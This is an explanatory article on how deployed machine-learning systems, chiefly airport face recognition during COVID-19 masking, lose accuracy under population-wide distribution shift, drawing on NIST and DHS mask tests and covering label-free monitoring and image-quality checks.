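# Sudden population-wide changes in appearance and how deployed AI systems can detect that they have become unreliable

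## What changes when a whole population looks different

Some airports use face recognition to check travellers at the boarding gate. A camera photographs the traveller, and software compares this new image, called the probe, with stored reference images, usually from a passport or visa application. If the match is close enough, the traveller boards. By May 2020, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) and its partner airlines had brought the technology to 27 American airports, according to *Facial Recognition* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Developers had built such software mostly for uncovered faces, but within weeks of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, many travellers were wearing masks.

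The camera at such a gate still works and the software still returns answers, but many more of them are wrong. The same thing can happen to other vision systems when the lighting changes across a whole site, or when snow covers the roads of a city with driverless cars. Conventional software often gives an error message when it receives the wrong type of input, but *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) notes that machine learning systems "tend to fail silently".

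In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) listed this problem, which they called robustness to distributional change, among five practical research problems. They wanted a model trained on one distribution of data and used on another to often perform well on the new data, and to detect when it was performing badly. In their own work, some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very poorly on noisy ones, yet often assign high confidence to the wrong answers. An operator who has bought a finished system and cannot rebuild it has to rely mostly on the system's ability to detect its own poor performance.

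### Covariate shift

Write x for an input and y for the correct answer. At the gate, x is a pair of photographs and y is either "same person" or "different people". Two quantities then describe the situation: p(x), how often each kind of input turns up, and p(y|x), how likely each answer is to be correct given the input. Covariate shift is the case in which the first changes and the second does not:

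p_before(x) ≠ p_after(x), while p_before(y|x) = p_after(y|x).

*Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) illustrates a change in appearance with a classifier that learned to recognize dogs from pictures taken on grass. It is then shown a picture that should still be labeled "dog", but the dog is wearing a raincoat against a dark background.

In label shift, the class frequencies p(y) change but each class looks the same as before, as when flu season brings more flu patients with the usual symptoms. In a third kind of change, the right answer for a given input changes, so p(y|x) changes. For example, when an airline tightens its cabin baggage rules, software that sorts bags by photograph may need to give the same bag a different label.

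Masks hide part of the input, and hidden features do not always produce covariate shift. In *Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift*, Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022) prove that the problem reduces to covariate shift when the data mark which values are missing and the gaps don't depend on the hidden values. If the gaps aren't marked, the result may not be covariate shift. Their example comes from a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, in a region where the true share was between 75.7% and 90.3%. A blank could mean "unvaccinated" or "nobody wrote it down". If the provider added a vaccination question to its intake form, the meaning of a blank would suddenly change, and so would the relation between record and patient.

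A mask is close to a marked gap, since anyone looking at the photograph can see that something covers the mouth. The masked gate is therefore roughly a case of covariate shift. But if impostors turn up more often because a mask makes a good disguise, a given masked pair becomes less likely to show the same person, and p(y|x) changes too. Amodei and colleagues call the covariate shift assumption very strong and untestable, because checking it requires correct answers that an operator usually lacks.

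It may seem that covariate shift should do no harm to a model that has learned p(y|x) perfectly. It does harm even then. The best any model can do with an input x is to pick the most probable answer, and it will still be wrong with probability 1 − max p(y|x). Its overall error rate is the average of that quantity over the inputs that turn up:

error = Σ p(x) · [1 − max p(y|x)].

Suppose an ideal model is right on 99.5% of bare faces and 95% of masked ones (the figures are invented). If 2% of travellers wear masks, its accuracy is 99.4%. If 90% do, its accuracy is about 95.5%, even though no better model could have avoided its mistakes. Accuracy falls because masks hide the mouth and nose, which Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) point out carry information useful for recognition in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology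 (NIST).

A real model loses more than this because its training gave it little or no practice on such inputs. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out that when a system learns by imitating an expert, even infinite data from the old environment cannot determine what the expert would do in situations that occur only in the new one. Their example is a car trained only on dry, sunny roads that attempts a normal turn in a blizzard. Training on masked faces can recover this additional loss, but not the first.

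### The decision threshold and the two kinds of error

Face recognition software gives each comparison a similarity score, and scores at or above a threshold T, which the operator sets in advance, count as a match. The false non-match rate, FNMR(T), is the share of same-person comparisons that score below T, which the system wrongly rejects. The false match rate, FMR(T), is the share of different-person comparisons that score at or above T, which the system wrongly accepts. Here are ten invented comparisons, each scored once with a probe photo of the bare face and once with a masked one.

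| Comparison | Same person? | Score, bare | Score, masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| 2 | yes | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| 3 | yes | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| 4 | yes | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 5 | yes | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| 6 | no | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 7 | no | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 8 | no | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 9 | no | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 10 | no | 0.15 | 0.14 |

At T = 0.60, the system wrongly rejects one in five genuine travellers on bare faces (comparison 5) and wrongly accepts one in five impostors (comparison 6). With masks on, the same threshold rejects three in five genuine travellers and accepts no impostors. Lowering T to 0.50 brings the FNMR back to 20%, but comparisons 6 and 7 then both pass, which raises the FMR to 40%. The masks have pushed the genuine and impostor scores closer together, so no choice of T brings both rates back to 20%.

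Real systems use much stricter thresholds. When NIST set each algorithm's threshold to accept one impostor comparison in 100,000 on unmasked images, masks raised the false non-match rate (FNMR) of the most accurate algorithms from about 0.3% to about 5%, and many others did far worse.

### Sudden and everywhere at once

If a gate fails to match 1% of genuine travellers, and each failure is independent of the others, a flight of 200 people will produce about two failures, and fewer than one flight in 200 will produce more than six. One member of staff with a passport reader can handle that. The calculation no longer holds when a change affects everybody, because the errors then have the same cause and are not independent.

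In 2019, GAO staff watched five flights at three airports. On one of them, the facial recognition system failed to match about 25% of travellers, even after repeated attempts. CBP traced the failures to the cameras and lighting at the gate, and found similar problems on other flights at that airport. Trying again didn't help because each new photograph was taken in the same bad light. Ngan and colleagues warn that the same may be true of masks, because a second attempt helps a traveller who looked away but may not help one whose mask the algorithm handles badly every time.

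Past accuracy also stops predicting future accuracy. In CBP's formal test in May and June 2019, the system correctly matched 98% of travellers' photographs, and officials told GAO that consistently high match rates had made them confident that they did not need more comprehensive monitoring. But an accuracy estimate applies to new cases only while they come from the same distribution as the cases used to produce it, which in this test were faces photographed in the lighting of early summer 2019.

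Retraining takes longer than a sudden change allows. NIST's first masked-face test, published in July 2020, covered algorithms that developers had submitted by mid-March. Its follow-up on algorithms submitted with masks in mind, NIST (2020), is dated 30 November. Some vendors had mask-capable products by July, so new software arrived sooner than the gap between the reports suggests, but buyers waited roughly that long for NIST's figures on whether it worked.

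### Visible shifts and harmful ones

A change can be obvious to anyone watching the camera feed and cost almost nothing. When winter comes, most travellers arrive in coats, and software that crops the picture to the face is none the worse for it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that alarms should ignore changes like this, because needless alarms cause delay and expense. They define harm by the model's risk R, its expected loss, which is simply the error rate if each wrong answer costs 1 and each right answer costs 0. A shift is harmful when

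R_now > R_baseline + ε,

where ε is a tolerance that the operator chooses beforehand, say five percentage points of accuracy.

On this definition, harm depends on the model as well as on the shift. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained three image classifiers on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on another. Accuracy fell from 97.5% to 88.2% for ResNet-18, a fairly small network, and from 97.9% to 93.3% for ViT-B/16, a larger one. With a tolerance of five points, the same change of photographs is harmful to the first model but tolerable for the second, and a monitor that examined only the photographs could not distinguish the two cases.

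How quickly a monitor detects a change also depends on the period over which it averages the risk. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compares the baseline with the average risk since monitoring began. This works better for slow decay than for an abrupt change, such as the week when masks arrive. Suppose the baseline error rate is 2%, the tolerance is three percentage points, and the error rate jumps to 20% after a hundred days at the baseline. The running average then takes another twenty days to reach 5%. An average over a shorter period, such as the last day, is better suited to abrupt changes.

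### Why operators seldom know their current accuracy

Calculating FNMR, FMR and risk requires the correct answers, or labels. Developers have plenty of labels during training, but after deployment they can be hard to get and may arrive late or never. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives the reasons: labels can be expensive, they may need a person to produce them, and some predictions concern events that haven't happened yet. One of the paper's models predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. If that model began to fail, the hospital could wait two weeks for the full outcomes of that day's predictions.

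At a boarding gate, the operator of a face recognition system can form some idea of its false non-match rate (FNMR) but knows almost nothing about its false match rate (FMR). When the system rejects a traveller, an airline agent compares the traveller's face with the passport, so evidence of a false non-match is available within a minute or so if somebody records it. When the system accepts an impostor, the impostor boards the plane and nobody has a reason to check again.

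An operator can always measure the match rate, the share of photographs for which the system finds a match. It is a rough substitute for accuracy, since it counts rejected impostors together with rejected genuine travellers and leaves out anyone the camera never photographed. At CBP, a team of five analysts monitored it by reviewing two randomly chosen flights per airport per week. GAO objected that a fault at one terminal could go on for days or even weeks without CBP's knowledge. If one flight in ten leaves from a badly lit terminal, for example, two random flights will both miss that terminal in 81% of weeks. Masks on most travellers would show up on almost any flight the analysts drew, but only once they reviewed that week's sample. By April 2021 CBP had given GAO documentation of automatic performance reports, including a daily summary, and of alerts for system outages. It also kept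 the weekly sample.

### One doubtful input, or a changed stream

Even without labels, an operator can examine the inputs and the model's scores to check whether a single input is doubtful and whether the whole stream has changed. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish these tasks by the number of examples, calling the task anomaly detection when there is one example and shift detection when there are many. The operator can use anomaly detection to decide how to handle one traveller, whom the system can decline to judge and pass to an agent, and shift detection to decide what to do with the gate itself.

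Checks on single photographs and checks on the whole population cannot replace each other. Airports had occasional masked travellers long before 2020, and no single photograph of one would have justified closing a gate. The change in 2020 was in how many travellers wore masks. Conversely, a photograph with a hand across the face needs an agent's attention but is no evidence about the next traveller. Rabanser and colleagues caution that their tests on whole samples cannot decide whether any given image is out of place.

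Pooling many cases also makes a faint change easier to detect. If a shift moves some score by half of its standard deviation, an operator can learn very little from one case, but the average of 64 independent cases moves by four of its own standard deviations, which is hard to miss. Almansour and Tonguz found a similar pattern on their aerial photographs. Methods that scored one image at a time took under four milliseconds, but they scored a randomly chosen shifted image above a randomly chosen familiar one only 71% to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Methods that tested windows of 16, 32 or 64 images generally detected the shift more often as the window grew, though some performed poorly at the smaller sizes.

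Filling the window delays detection. Almansour and Tonguz left this delay out of their timings because it depends on the application. At a gate that boards one traveller every ten seconds, collecting 64 photographs takes nearly eleven minutes, and by then 64 people have gone through the check.

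## Measuring how much accuracy falls when faces are masked

An operator can test how a face recognition system will handle masked travellers before any arrive. In 2020 NIST had millions of border photographs but had not collected any of people in masks, so it used software to draw masks on the photographs it had and reran the comparisons. The error rates from that year are now mainly of historical interest because developers have since improved their software a good deal. Operators can still use the method to test the effect of masks or any other change in appearance that software can imitate, such as dim light.

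### NIST's procedure

NIST runs a standing test to which developers send face recognition algorithms, which here means finished programs that NIST runs without training or adjusting them. For their July 2020 report, Ngan and colleagues tested 89 of them, roughly as follows:

1. They gathered stored photographs. The reference images were 1,019,232 portraits from applications for immigration benefits, with a white background and proper lighting. The probes were 5,225,633 webcam pictures of travellers entering the United States, some of them tilted or underexposed.
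2. They ran each algorithm on the unmasked pictures and set its threshold T so that one impostor comparison in 100,000 would pass. In symbols, T = Q(1 − FMR), where Q is the quantile function of the impostor scores and FMR is 0.00001.
3. They drew a mask on every probe. A free program called Dlib located key points on the face, and the mask was a solid shape with its outline fixed by those points. Where Dlib found no face, they used the position of the eyes.
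4. They ran the algorithm again with T unchanged and compared the error rates with and without masks.

NIST kept the same threshold for masked faces because most deployed systems have a fixed one. If it had picked a new threshold, its results would have applied to a system whose operator had already noticed the problem and adjusted.

NIST's test used 6.2 million images of 1 million people, according to its July report, though the 1 million seems to count only the people in the reference images. In a conference talk that October, *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks*, Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020) reported 3,225,633 genuine comparisons and 200 million impostor comparisons.

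An operator needs only about 1,800 genuine pairs to measure a false non-match rate (FNMR) of 5% to within one percentage point. Measuring the false match rate (FMR) takes more comparisons because false matches are rare. By the rule of three, a statistical rule of thumb, N independent comparisons can support a claim about rates down to about 3/N, so a rate of one in 100,000 takes at least 300,000 impostor comparisons. Photographs of 600 people supply 359,400 if the operator compares each person's probe with everyone else's reference image. Ngan and colleagues caution that comparisons which reuse the same images are not independent, so the real requirement is somewhat higher.

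### How software from before the pandemic performed

Masks raised the FNMR of every algorithm. The rise from 0.3% to about 5% for the most accurate ones came with the largest masks that NIST drew, which reached nearly to the eyes and hid about 70% of the face. Some algorithms that wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of bare faces rejected between 20% and 50% of masked ones. Here are five of the 89, all tested with wide, light-blue masks:

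| Algorithm | No mask | Mask below the nose | Typical mask | Mask near the eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepglint-002 | 0.39% | 0.77% | 2.37% | 4.55% |
| paravision-004 | 0.88% | 1.24% | 2.81% | 4.76% |
| visionlabs-008 | 0.34% | 1.39% | 5.79% | 10.14% |
| neurotechnology-008 | 1.00% | 7.94% | 34.50% | 44.60% |
| tevian-005 | 0.61% | 9.61% | 50.44% | not run |

A buyer who looked only at results for bare faces would have preferred Tevian's algorithm to Paravision's, but Tevian's failed 18 times as often as Paravision's on travellers in typical masks. Paravision's ranked 31st on bare faces and second on masked ones. If a gate could tolerate a drop in accuracy of five percentage points, typical masks would have been harmless with Deepglint's software but disastrous with Tevian's.

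Accuracy falls much further when a mask covers more of the face. Ngan and colleagues report that the median algorithm's false non-match rate (FNMR) rose by a factor of about 10 with a mask below the nose, 25 with a typical mask and 36 with one reaching close to the eyes. Wide masks that stretched across the cheeks produced about twice as many false rejections as rounder ones.

Most algorithms also did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones. Neurotechnology's algorithm, for example, rejected 34.5% of genuine travellers in typical light-blue masks and 48.9% in black ones. NIST does not know the cause, but masks of the same shape hide the same part of the face whatever their colour, so the difference must come from how the software processes an unfamiliar patch of colour, not from lost information. Better training could presumably remove it.

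The follow-up report that November, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), added red and white masks. One newer algorithm, from Cyberlink, rejected about 13% of genuine travellers in white masks, 14% in light blue, 16% in black and 43% in red. An operator who had tested it only with light blue masks would not have discovered the much higher rejection rate for red ones.

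### Faces for which the software produces no template

Before the software can compare two faces, it has to turn each photograph into a template, a compact numerical description of the face. Ngan and colleagues give two possible reasons why it sometimes fails to produce one. The algorithm may not detect a face, or it "electively chooses not to extract features from it". The second reason is relevant to designing systems that recognise their own limits, because it means that some commercial products were already rejecting certain images.

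NIST counted a failure whenever the software returned an error code or a template smaller than 60 bytes. It needed the size rule because some algorithms reported success but returned an empty default structure. An operator who logs only error codes would miss these failures.

In its accuracy figures NIST gave every comparison with a missing template a low similarity score, so a failure to template raises the FNMR and lowers the FMR. It also published the failures separately, from 10,000 images of each kind of mask. Setting the two sets of figures side by side reveals very different behaviour (these are again for typical, wide, light-blue masks):

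| Algorithm | Failure to template | FNMR |
|---|---|---|
| 3divi-004 | 59.9% | 67.6% |
| deepglint-002 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| idemia-005 | 0.7% | 64.7% |
| aifirst-001 | 0.0% | 25.7% |

The algorithms from 3Divi and Idemia failed about equally often. But most of 3Divi's failures were missing templates, which a gate can log and count as they happen. Idemia's algorithm produced a template for more than 99% of the masked faces, then failed to match nearly two thirds of them. The comparison is approximate because the two columns come from different samples of images, but the difference between the algorithms is far too large for sampling to explain.

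A sudden rise in failures to template is good, easily collected evidence of a problem, but a low rate doesn't show that the system is working well. Ngan and colleagues add that even when an algorithm produces a template, it may have mistaken another part of the picture for a face.

An algorithm can also decline too many faces. Two of the submitted algorithms produced no template for any masked face, and NIST left them out of the matching tests. Such an algorithm would never accept a masked impostor, but it would also send every masked traveller at a gate to the agent.

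### Software submitted after March 2020

The November report covers 152 algorithms, 65 of which reached NIST after mid-March 2020. Their developers knew that NIST would run them on masked faces, though NIST did not know which ones had been designed to handle masks.

Progress was quick but uneven. Ngan and colleagues reported that the median FNMR on masked faces fell by around 25%. Some developers did far better, such as Idemia, whose new version rejected 5.4% of genuine travellers in typical light-blue masks, down from 64.7% for its predecessor. Yet other new algorithms that were very accurate on bare faces still failed on 10% to 40% of masked ones. Of all 152 algorithms, Deepglint's from 2019, submitted before the pandemic began, had the lowest error rate on faces in typical light-blue masks.

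In their October talk, Ngan and colleagues estimated that masks had set face recognition back by two to three years. The November report similarly compares the best masked results with the best unmasked results of mid-2017. That is a modest setback for the field as a whole, but the comparison is not much help to a single operator, who usually runs one algorithm and might have had any of the results above. NIST advised operators to "know your algorithm", and preferably to measure its accuracy on their own images with real masks.

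### Masks in both photographs

When only the new photograph shows a mask, the false match rate (FMR) usually falls slightly, by less than a factor of two in NIST's tests. Hiding the mouth and nose makes two photographs look less alike, whether they show the same person or different people. A gate that compares masked travellers with their passport photographs therefore rejects more genuine travellers but doesn't usually accept more impostors.

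In November Ngan and colleagues added a case that the July report had left out, with masks in both photographs. This could happen at an airport that photographs travellers at check-in and compares them with that picture at later checkpoints. Many algorithms rejected fewer genuine travellers than when only the probe was masked, but at the same threshold most of them had an FMR 10 to 100 times higher. A threshold set to accept one stranger in 100,000 would accept between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000.

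The likely reason is that both pictures contain a large patch of the same material in the same place, which raises the similarity score in software trained on bare faces, even when the people are different. NIST's drawn masks may have exaggerated this effect, since masks of one shape and colour resemble each other more than the varied masks real travellers wear.

NIST's tests compared one photograph with one other. The consequences are worse for a gate that compares each traveller with every stored photograph for the flight. If there are 200 of them and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a stranger matches at least one is

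1 − (1 − FMR)²⁰⁰,

which is 0.2% when the FMR is one in 100,000 and 18% when it is one in 1,000.

A rise in false acceptances is more dangerous than a rise in false rejections, because an accepted impostor can do more harm than a delayed passenger. It is also harder to notice, because nobody checks the travellers whom the system accepts. The match rate may even improve, since the system now accepts more genuine travellers as well as more impostors. An operator who monitored rejections would see fewer of them and might conclude that the problem with masks had gone away. In an example from NIST, a stranger would be far more likely to unlock a smartphone if its owner had worn a mask when setting up face recognition.

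Two algorithms, from the developers Idemia and Pensees, kept about the same FMR whether neither, one or both of the photographs showed a mask. NIST does not know how they work, but Ngan and colleagues sketch a design that might achieve this. The software first runs a mask detector. From a bare face it makes one template of the whole face and another of the region around the eyes, and from a masked face it makes only the eye-region template. It then compares whole faces when both are bare and eye regions otherwise, so it does not compare the masks.

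An operator who cannot change the software can take simpler steps, such as making sure that every stored photograph shows a bare face, or setting a higher threshold for pairs in which both faces are masked, though this causes more false rejections. Either way, the operator has to include such pairs in the test, because a test with only masked probes would not show how often the software wrongly matches two masked faces.

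### Why a second attempt may not help

Gates usually let a rejected traveller try again, whereas NIST's error rates count single comparisons. Suppose a share s of travellers wear masks that the algorithm gets wrong every time, and everyone else fails with probability r on each attempt, independently. After k attempts the share still rejected is

s + (1 − s) · rᵏ.

If 5% of travellers fail the first time and all of those failures are chance (s = 0), only 0.25% will still fail after a second attempt. If instead 4% always fail and another 1% fail by chance, about 4% will still fail after two attempts or ten. NIST's figure of 5% is compatible with either case. An operator can tell which case applies by photographing each volunteer several times in the same mask and counting how many fail every time.

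Retrying works better if something changes between attempts. Ngan and colleagues included masks drawn below the nose because an operator might reasonably ask travellers to lower theirs briefly. In the first table above, lowering the mask cuts the FNMR of Deepglint's algorithm from 2.37% to 0.77% and Tevian's from 50% to under 10%. Exposing the nose during a pandemic raises the risk of infection, so an operator might prefer to ask only those whom the system has already rejected. Extra attempts also weaken security, because impostors get them too, and two independent attempts nearly double the chance of a false match.

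### What drawn masks leave out

Drawing masks onto pictures is fast, and NIST could do it to millions of them, change one property of the mask at a time, and test every algorithm on the same images.

However, the images with drawn masks were unrealistic in several ways. Software fitted each mask to the face beneath it, while mass-produced masks gape on some people and ride up on others. None of the drawn masks had patterns or logos. NIST did not add glasses or eye protection, and most of the people were looking at the camera.

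A more serious limitation is that NIST drew the masks onto existing photographs, which had been exposed for bare faces. Ngan and colleagues point out that at a real gate, a dark mask reflects less light, so an automatic camera may brighten the picture and wash out the region around the eyes, which the algorithm now depends on. A white mask may have the opposite effect. A camera that waits until it detects a face may also focus poorly on a masked one or fail to take a usable picture. A test on drawn masks measures only what happens after the picture is taken, so it can easily underestimate how many travellers a gate will fail.

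### Trials with real masks

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested whole systems, including cameras, at its Biometric Technology Rally, a yearly trial with volunteers at a Maryland facility. According to *Facial Recognition Research Needs* (Vemury, 2020), 582 volunteers used six commercial camera systems at the 2020 rally, with and without their own masks. DHS also photographed the volunteers under controlled conditions in three standard masks, two surgical and one rounded.

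DHS paired each of the six camera systems with each of ten matching algorithms, making 60 configurations. Inavate's *Homeland Security test sees 96% facial recognition success* reports that the median configuration identified 93% of people without masks and 77% of people with them. The best configuration identified everyone without a mask and, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*, 96% of people with one.

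The rally's figures are not directly comparable with NIST's, because they count a traveller as a failure if the camera took no picture and were not measured at NIST's threshold of one false match in 100,000. Still, in both tests masks lowered the accuracy of the best systems by about four or five percentage points and that of typical systems by much more. Since the rally used real people and real masks, NIST's main finding was evidently not caused by its use of software to draw the masks.

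The rally also examined differences between groups of people, which NIST had put off. AFCEA's *DHS Testing Shows Masks Complicate Racial Picture on Facial Recognition* (2021) breaks down the results by volunteers' self-reported race. DHS had set a minimum standard of 95% success in photographing and matching people. Without masks, 32 of the 60 configurations met the standard for white volunteers and 22 met it for Black volunteers. With masks, the best overall success rate was 96%, and the top performers still met the standard for the other groups, but no configuration met it for Black volunteers.

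Some of those extra errors occurred before matching, because the camera more often failed to take a picture of Black volunteers. Yevgeniy Sirotin, the test facility's technical director, suggested that masks disrupt the local contrast that software uses to find a face, especially when a bright white mask is next to darker skin. If he is right, better cameras and lighting would reduce the disparity without changing the matching algorithm.

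Sirotin (2022) analysed rallies from several years and found that matching scores were more closely related to skin tone than to race, and that cameras more often failed to capture volunteers with darker skin. Skin tone affected the scores in 85 of 158 combinations of camera and algorithm. The study was not specifically about masks, and Sirotin notes that poor image quality may explain some of the effects. Still, it suggests that operators running a trial should record skin tone and calculate failure rates separately for lighter and darker skin.

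In the 2021 rally, 601 people tried 50 combinations of camera and algorithm. Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains* (2022) reports an average identification rate of 95% without masks and 86% with them. The masked rate was up from 77% the year before, but the two figures are hard to compare because the earlier one is a median and the systems were different. Across the whole rally, systems identified people with darker skin 93% of the time and people with lighter skin 97% of the time, although the best system made no errors on people with darker skin.

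In the 2021 results, three quarters of the errors happened while the system was taking the photograph and a quarter during matching. If the proportion was similar for masked people, ten or eleven of the 14 in every 100 whom the systems failed to identify never reached the matching stage. A test on stored photographs would have missed nearly all of those failures.

An operator therefore needs both kinds of test. Drawing masks on stored photographs can supply enough comparisons to measure the FMR, which no affordable trial with volunteers could do. A trial at the actual gate can reveal capture failures, even with few volunteers. If the true failure rate is 23%, a trial with 100 volunteers will usually measure it to within about eight percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish it from a rate of 7%.

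### The latest results

NIST kept testing algorithms with drawn masks after 2020, and in 2023 it renamed the test Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, a page by the vendor Neurotechnology, gives the standings on 20 December 2023, after 263 submissions. The lowest FNMR was 0.60% on masked probes and 0.13% on unmasked probes. Neurotechnology says both figures are for an FMR of one in a million, which is ten times stricter than the setting in the 2020 reports.

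That is a large improvement on November 2020, when the lowest FNMR with a typical light-blue mask was about 2.4% at the looser setting. The FNMR of Neurotechnology's algorithm with that kind of mask fell from 34.5% in the July 2020 report to 0.75% in 2023, though the masks may not have been identical. By the end of 2023, the best software rejected masked faces only about twice as often as the best software of 2020 had rejected unmasked ones.

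Masks still reduced accuracy, since the best FNMR with them was more than four times the best without them. The figures are also three years old, and they come from the top-ranked algorithms, tested on masks added digitally to photos. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* page, updated in March 2025, still gives the November 2020 report as its published account of masked faces. The operator of a gate that still runs a 2019 algorithm should expect error rates like those in the July 2020 report.

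## Checking images for covered faces, bad light and blinded cameras

Operators who know that masks or dim light cause errors can use software to check each image for them before the model gives its answer. These checks need no labels because they measure the image itself, so they can run on every image from the first day. Developers have built checks for covered faces, underexposure, overexposure, glare, blur and blocked lenses, each designed for a problem identified in advance.

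### Measure, compare, act

A check measures some property of the image, compares the result with a limit, and triggers an action if the result is beyond it. To find glare, for instance, software can calculate the share of pixels close to the brightest value that the camera can record:

g = (pixels with brightness of 250 or more) / (all pixels),

on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the limit is 0.1 and a low sun bleaches a fifth of the picture, the picture fails. Counting very dark pixels detects underexposure in the same way. Blur weakens the contrast between neighbouring pixels, and dirt on a car's camera leaves a patch that stays still while the rest of the scene moves. For a covered face, developers can train a model to outline the covering, and the software then divides the covered area by the area of the face.

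The simplest response to a faulty image is to ask for another photograph. Yang (2025), in *NIST FATE Quality Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD)*, gives the example of passport photo software that detects a head turned by 20 degrees and displays "Face forward". Grother (2021), in *why measure quality*, explains that faults like this come from the person's behaviour and usually disappear when the person tries again, whereas faults in the lighting or camera persist until somebody changes the system. The gate that GAO staff watched in 2019 had poor lighting and cameras, which are faults of the second kind.

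NIST runs a standing test of image-quality software, and its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* describes two other uses for quality scores. When a score is low, a gate can switch to another way of identifying the person, such as a fingerprint. The operator can also compare scores across a large collection of images to find differences between sites, seasons or times of day.

### When nearly everyone fails the check

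The right action depends on how many people it will affect. Suppose a mask detector catches 95% of masks and wrongly flags 2% of bare faces (both figures are invented). On a flight of 200 people, it would produce these results on average:

| | 2% wear masks | 90% wear masks |
|---|---|---|
| Travellers flagged | 8 | 171 |
| Of these, bare faces | 4 | fewer than 1 |
| Masks missed | fewer than 1 | 9 |

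When few people wear masks, half of the flags are wrong, but an agent can easily check eight passports. When most people wear masks, nearly all the flags are right, but the agent has 171 passports to check. A rule that worked well in 2019 would have nearly closed the gate in 2020, even though the detector had not become worse.

Ngan and colleagues outlined a design in which the software compares only the region around the eyes when someone wears a mask, so the gate can keep working. This comparison is less accurate than comparing two whole faces, but it avoids a long queue for the agent.

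The software would also treat the nine travellers whose masks it missed as bare-faced. The worst case is a pair of photographs with an undetected mask in each, because false matches are much more common when both faces are masked. If the detector missed 5% of masks at random, it would miss both masks in only one such pair in 400. But a detector trained on plain surgical masks may miss the same patterned mask every time, so operators should test it on unusual masks as well as common ones.

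### How well the checks measure defects

NIST has tested defect-detection software since July 2022, using photographs that the developers have never seen. To know the right answers, NIST places cameras at known angles, measures some photographs by hand, and uses software to add known amounts of a defect to others. Yang, Grother and colleagues (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, report results that include these:

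| Defect | Test images | Result, worst to best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Underexposure | 250, darkened by software | rank correlation 0.61 to 0.71 |
| Overexposure | 250, brightened by software | rank correlation 0.66 to 0.78 |
| Motion blur | 6,000, blurred by software | rank correlation 0.85 to 0.91 |
| Covered face | 30, covered area measured | median error 32 to 7 percentage points |

The rank correlation is 1 if the software always gives a higher value to an image with more of the defect, and 0 if its values are unrelated to the defect. By this measure, the programs detected blur better than bad exposure. The difference may come partly from how the original images were chosen. For the blur test, NIST chose originals with no visible blur, but it mentions no similar selection for the exposure tests, so some of those originals may already have been dark or bright.

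Exposure is also harder to judge because the brightness of a face depends on skin tone as well as lighting. A single limit on darkness could reject well-lit photographs of people with dark skin. Since July 2024, NIST's reports have included a section on how to set limits and how the measurements vary between demographic groups.

The results for covered faces are the most relevant to masks, but they are also the weakest evidence because they come from only 30 images and three programs from two developers. The median error was seven percentage points for both of Neurotechnology's programs and 32 for Rank One's. Yang and colleagues suggest that large errors come from different definitions of a covering, for example if a developer counts beards or glasses frames. An operator who set the limit at 30% without knowing that a program counts beards might reject bearded men. In December 2023 NIST replaced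 the measure with one that follows a draft international standard.

Any limit trades off two errors. Rejecting a good image wastes time and money, while accepting a bad one causes recognition errors later. Two versions of Neurotechnology's software, submitted a month apart in 2023, show the trade-off in a simpler task, counting the faces in a picture. The July version missed 2.5% of faces but reported 42 nonexistent faces per 100 pictures. The August version reported no nonexistent faces but missed 9.9% of the real ones.

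A badly damaged image can also leave the check with no result. In the test with artificially blurred photographs, one program gave no value for 10 of the undamaged faces and 31 of the most blurred ones. Operators should count a missing value as a failed check, because some software may otherwise treat it as zero and let the image through.

### Whether a low score predicts a wrong match

A check can measure a defect perfectly and still be of little use, if the recognition software copes well with that defect. NIST therefore also tests whether low-quality images are the ones that cause errors. Many programs combine their measurements into a single quality score for this purpose. Yang illustrates the method with eight comparisons, each of two photographs of the same person, sorted by the quality of the new photograph:

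| Quality | 97 | 94 | 74 | 68 | 57 | 32 | 29 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched? | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | no |

Three of the eight comparisons fail, so the false non-match rate (FNMR) is 37.5%. Discarding the photograph with the lowest quality score leaves two failures in seven, or 29%, and discarding the lowest three leaves one in five, or 20%. A perfect quality score would have ranked the three failures lowest, so discarding three photographs would have reduced the rate to zero. The remaining failure has a quality score of 74, so a minimum score high enough to exclude it would discard six of the eight photographs.

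In the real test, NIST sets the match threshold so that a group of 15 accurate recognition algorithms fails on 1% of genuine comparisons. It then discards the 1% of photographs with the lowest quality scores and counts the failures again. Perfect quality scoring would remove all the failures, but in practice some of the photographs that fail to match have good scores. NIST found that quality software is better at identifying the very least recognisable photographs than at finding the worst 5%.

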